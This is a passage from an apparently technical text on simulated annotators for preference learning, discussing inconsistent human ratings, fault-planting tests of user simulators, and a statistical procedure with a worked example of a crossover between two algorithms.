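The discussion so far has assumed that the person has a reward, even if nobody can identify it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no stable preference for an algorithm to recover. They draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

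They looked for the same behaviour in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' answers, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. PluriHarms contained three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, and a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

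Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, 4 to mistakes such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to ratings selected for inconsistency. The researchers also based the classification partly on the content of the exchange. For example, they counted conflicting ratings of a greeting as "no real opinion" because there was little to have an opinion about.

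When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than inconsistent ones. The paper's summary gives 13 points as the effect of removing the inconsistent group, but if the two groups gave equal numbers of ratings, removing one would move the overall average by only about half that.

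Part of the pattern may come from how consistency is measured. Somebody who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, so filtering for consistency would tend to keep the strictest annotators as well as the most thoughtful. The 18.6% shows that many majority labels depend on who is in the pool, but not whether the consistent annotators' labels are the correct ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

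The difficulty in designing a simulation is deciding what the ground-truth reward represents. Suppose an annotator compares a neutral answer about a celebrity with an opinionated one. They prefer the neutral answer when they think about balance and the opinionated one when they think about candour, and they think about balance 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would treat this as a mild preference, like the 60–40 vote on walking speed. But a different question might make them think about balance 90% of the time, which would raise the apparent difference in reward from 0.41 to 2.2 even though the answers were the same.

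An experimenter can simulate such a person by giving the teacher two rewards and choosing between them at random for each comparison. The experimenter then needs to grade the learned policy separately on each reward, as with groups that have different values. When the simulated annotator has no opinion, the teacher should answer at random, and the experimenter should leave those items out of the grading.

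The problem is probably less serious for control tasks, where participants usually receive a goal such as making a robot walk. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many pairs of texts differ clearly in quality and that people have stable preferences between them. An oracle is a more reasonable starting point for comparing such texts than for questions about harm or political neutrality.

### Testing the validation by planting faults

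Any simulated teacher needs some check against people, and that check may miss important errors. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this for simulated users who work with an AI agent to build things such as web apps and games. They added ten faults to a simulated user, one at a time, including pursuing a different goal, approving broken work, stopping too early and favouring a particular agent. They then replayed real sessions with and without each fault.

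An evaluation method counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its scores fell reliably. Of three earlier methods, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five. All three missed the user who favoured one agent, although this favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some scores rose when they should have fallen. When every simulated user approved broken work, VISTA's best score was higher for the faulty group than for the normal one in about 99% of comparisons.

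Zhou and colleagues' method detected all ten faults, but they also designed the faults, and a method with more scores has more chances to detect one. The difference between detecting and missing a fault could also be small. Favouritism lowered their measure of ranking agreement by 0.04, which counted as a detection, and lowered SimulatorArena's by 0.03, which did not.

Their results for early stopping show that two faults can offset each other in an overall score. The normal simulated user talked for more turns than real people did, so cutting its sessions short made their length more realistic. Scores based on overall similarity to real users therefore did not penalise the early stopping. Similarly, if a simulated teacher made too few random errors but had a bias that people lack, its total error rate could still look right.

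A simulator can resemble real users more closely and still be worse at ranking agents. In a comparison of six simulators on real sessions, SimulatorArena's simulated user ranked nine agents most accurately, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 was more realistic but reached only 0.44. SimulatorArena's put about four more of the 36 pairs of agents in the correct order, a difference that may not be reliable.

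The method is easy to apply to preference labels. Suppose a simulated teacher agrees with people on 80% of pairs and its errors are spread at random. The experimenter can write a second version that makes the same number of errors, all on pairs in which a robot has fallen over. If both versions get the same validation score, the validation cannot detect the concentrated errors, and the experimenter should measure agreement separately for different kinds of pairs.

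### A procedure

A study that takes these limits into account could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim to be tested. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define a simulated user in relation to a task, a system and a type of person, and the claim should name all three. "A beats B on walking tasks with 1,000 labels from untrained annotators" is testable, whereas "A is robust" is not. The claim should also specify how large a difference would matter.
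2. Collect a small human sample. Participants should know the scoring rule and be able to answer "equal" or "cannot tell". Some pairs should appear twice, and the data should record who gave each label.
3. Fit the teacher's parameters to this sample, and use the repeated pairs to separate random errors from systematic ones.
4. Vary the parameters across the range that the sample leaves plausible, instead of using only the best estimate.
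5. Add teachers that break the algorithms' assumptions, such as one that judges by regret or cannot see everything that happened. As Skalse and Abate observe, no model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of misspecification, so an algorithm that works only with the fitted teacher is a poor choice.
6. Hold some of the teachers back while tuning the algorithms, and use them only for the final comparison. Otherwise the developers may tune an algorithm to the quirks of the teachers, as the flight-booking program did with its simplest caller.
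7. Train the leading algorithms on labels from people, and check whether the predicted difference appears.

Step 3 requires only a little arithmetic. If a person slips at random with probability ε, two answers to the same pair will differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). If 9.5% of repeated answers differ, ε is therefore 5%. Suppose the same people contradict the scoring rule on 18% of pairs. If b is the share of pairs that they would get wrong without any slips, then

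0.18 = b(1 − ε) + (1 − b)ε,

which makes b about 14%. Most of these people's errors are systematic, and a teacher with 18% random flips would be a poor imitation of them. The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair and that people do not remember their first answer. If they do remember, the repeated pairs will make ε look too small.

### An example with a crossing point

Suppose a team has followed these steps for two algorithms, A and B. A learns quickly from good labels, while B is more cautious. The table gives invented normalised returns for teachers with different rates of random error:

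| Algorithm | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

A scores higher when the error rate is below 20%, and B scores higher above it. B has the higher average, but a team whose annotators err 10% of the time would do better with A, which scores 0.85 at that rate compared with B's 0.76. The average also depends on which error rates the experimenter included. Without the 40% column, A averages 0.74 and B averages 0.72, so the ranking reverses. The crossing point stays at 20% in both cases, and readers can compare it with their own annotators' error rate.

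That comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of the human error rate. In the sample above, 18% of labels were wrong, and if it contained 200 independent labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 23%. Interpolating between the columns gives A a lead of 0.06 at the lower end and B a lead of about 0.05 at the upper end. The sample therefore favours A slightly but doesn't establish that A is better.

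But the labels are unlikely to be independent. If ten people gave twenty labels each and differed moderately in skill (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the sample would carry about as much information as 69 independent labels. The interval would then run from 9% to 27%, and either algorithm could be ahead by about 0.10. More labels from the same ten people would help only a little, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few people.

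The crossing point is uncertain too. With ten runs per algorithm and a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.045. An error of that size near the crossing point would move the crossing point down to 15% or up to 23%. A report should therefore give ranges for both the crossing point and the human error rate.

The type of error also matters. The table describes random flips, but most of the errors in the human sample were systematic. The team should repeat the test with a teacher that always gets the same 14% of pairs wrong and makes random errors on 5%, then vary the systematic share. If the crossing came at a total error rate of 12% with this kind of teacher, the same sample would favor B instead of A. The crossing could also depend on which pairs the teacher gets wrong, as the experiments with feature-dependent noise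 suggest.

A human trial could check these predictions, but the number of labels it needs depends on the annotators' error rate. At an error rate of 18%, A's predicted lead in the table is only 0.018. Detecting a difference that small four times out of five would take about 480 runs per algorithm, or nearly a million labels in total at 1,000 per run. Detecting it would also be of little use, since the two algorithms would perform almost equally well.

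If the team could train its annotators to err only 10% of the time, the predicted lead would be 0.09. Twenty runs per algorithm would then be enough, requiring 40,000 labels, or about 44 hours of work at four seconds per label. A clear win for B in that trial would be strong evidence that the simulated teachers had left out something important about the human annotators.
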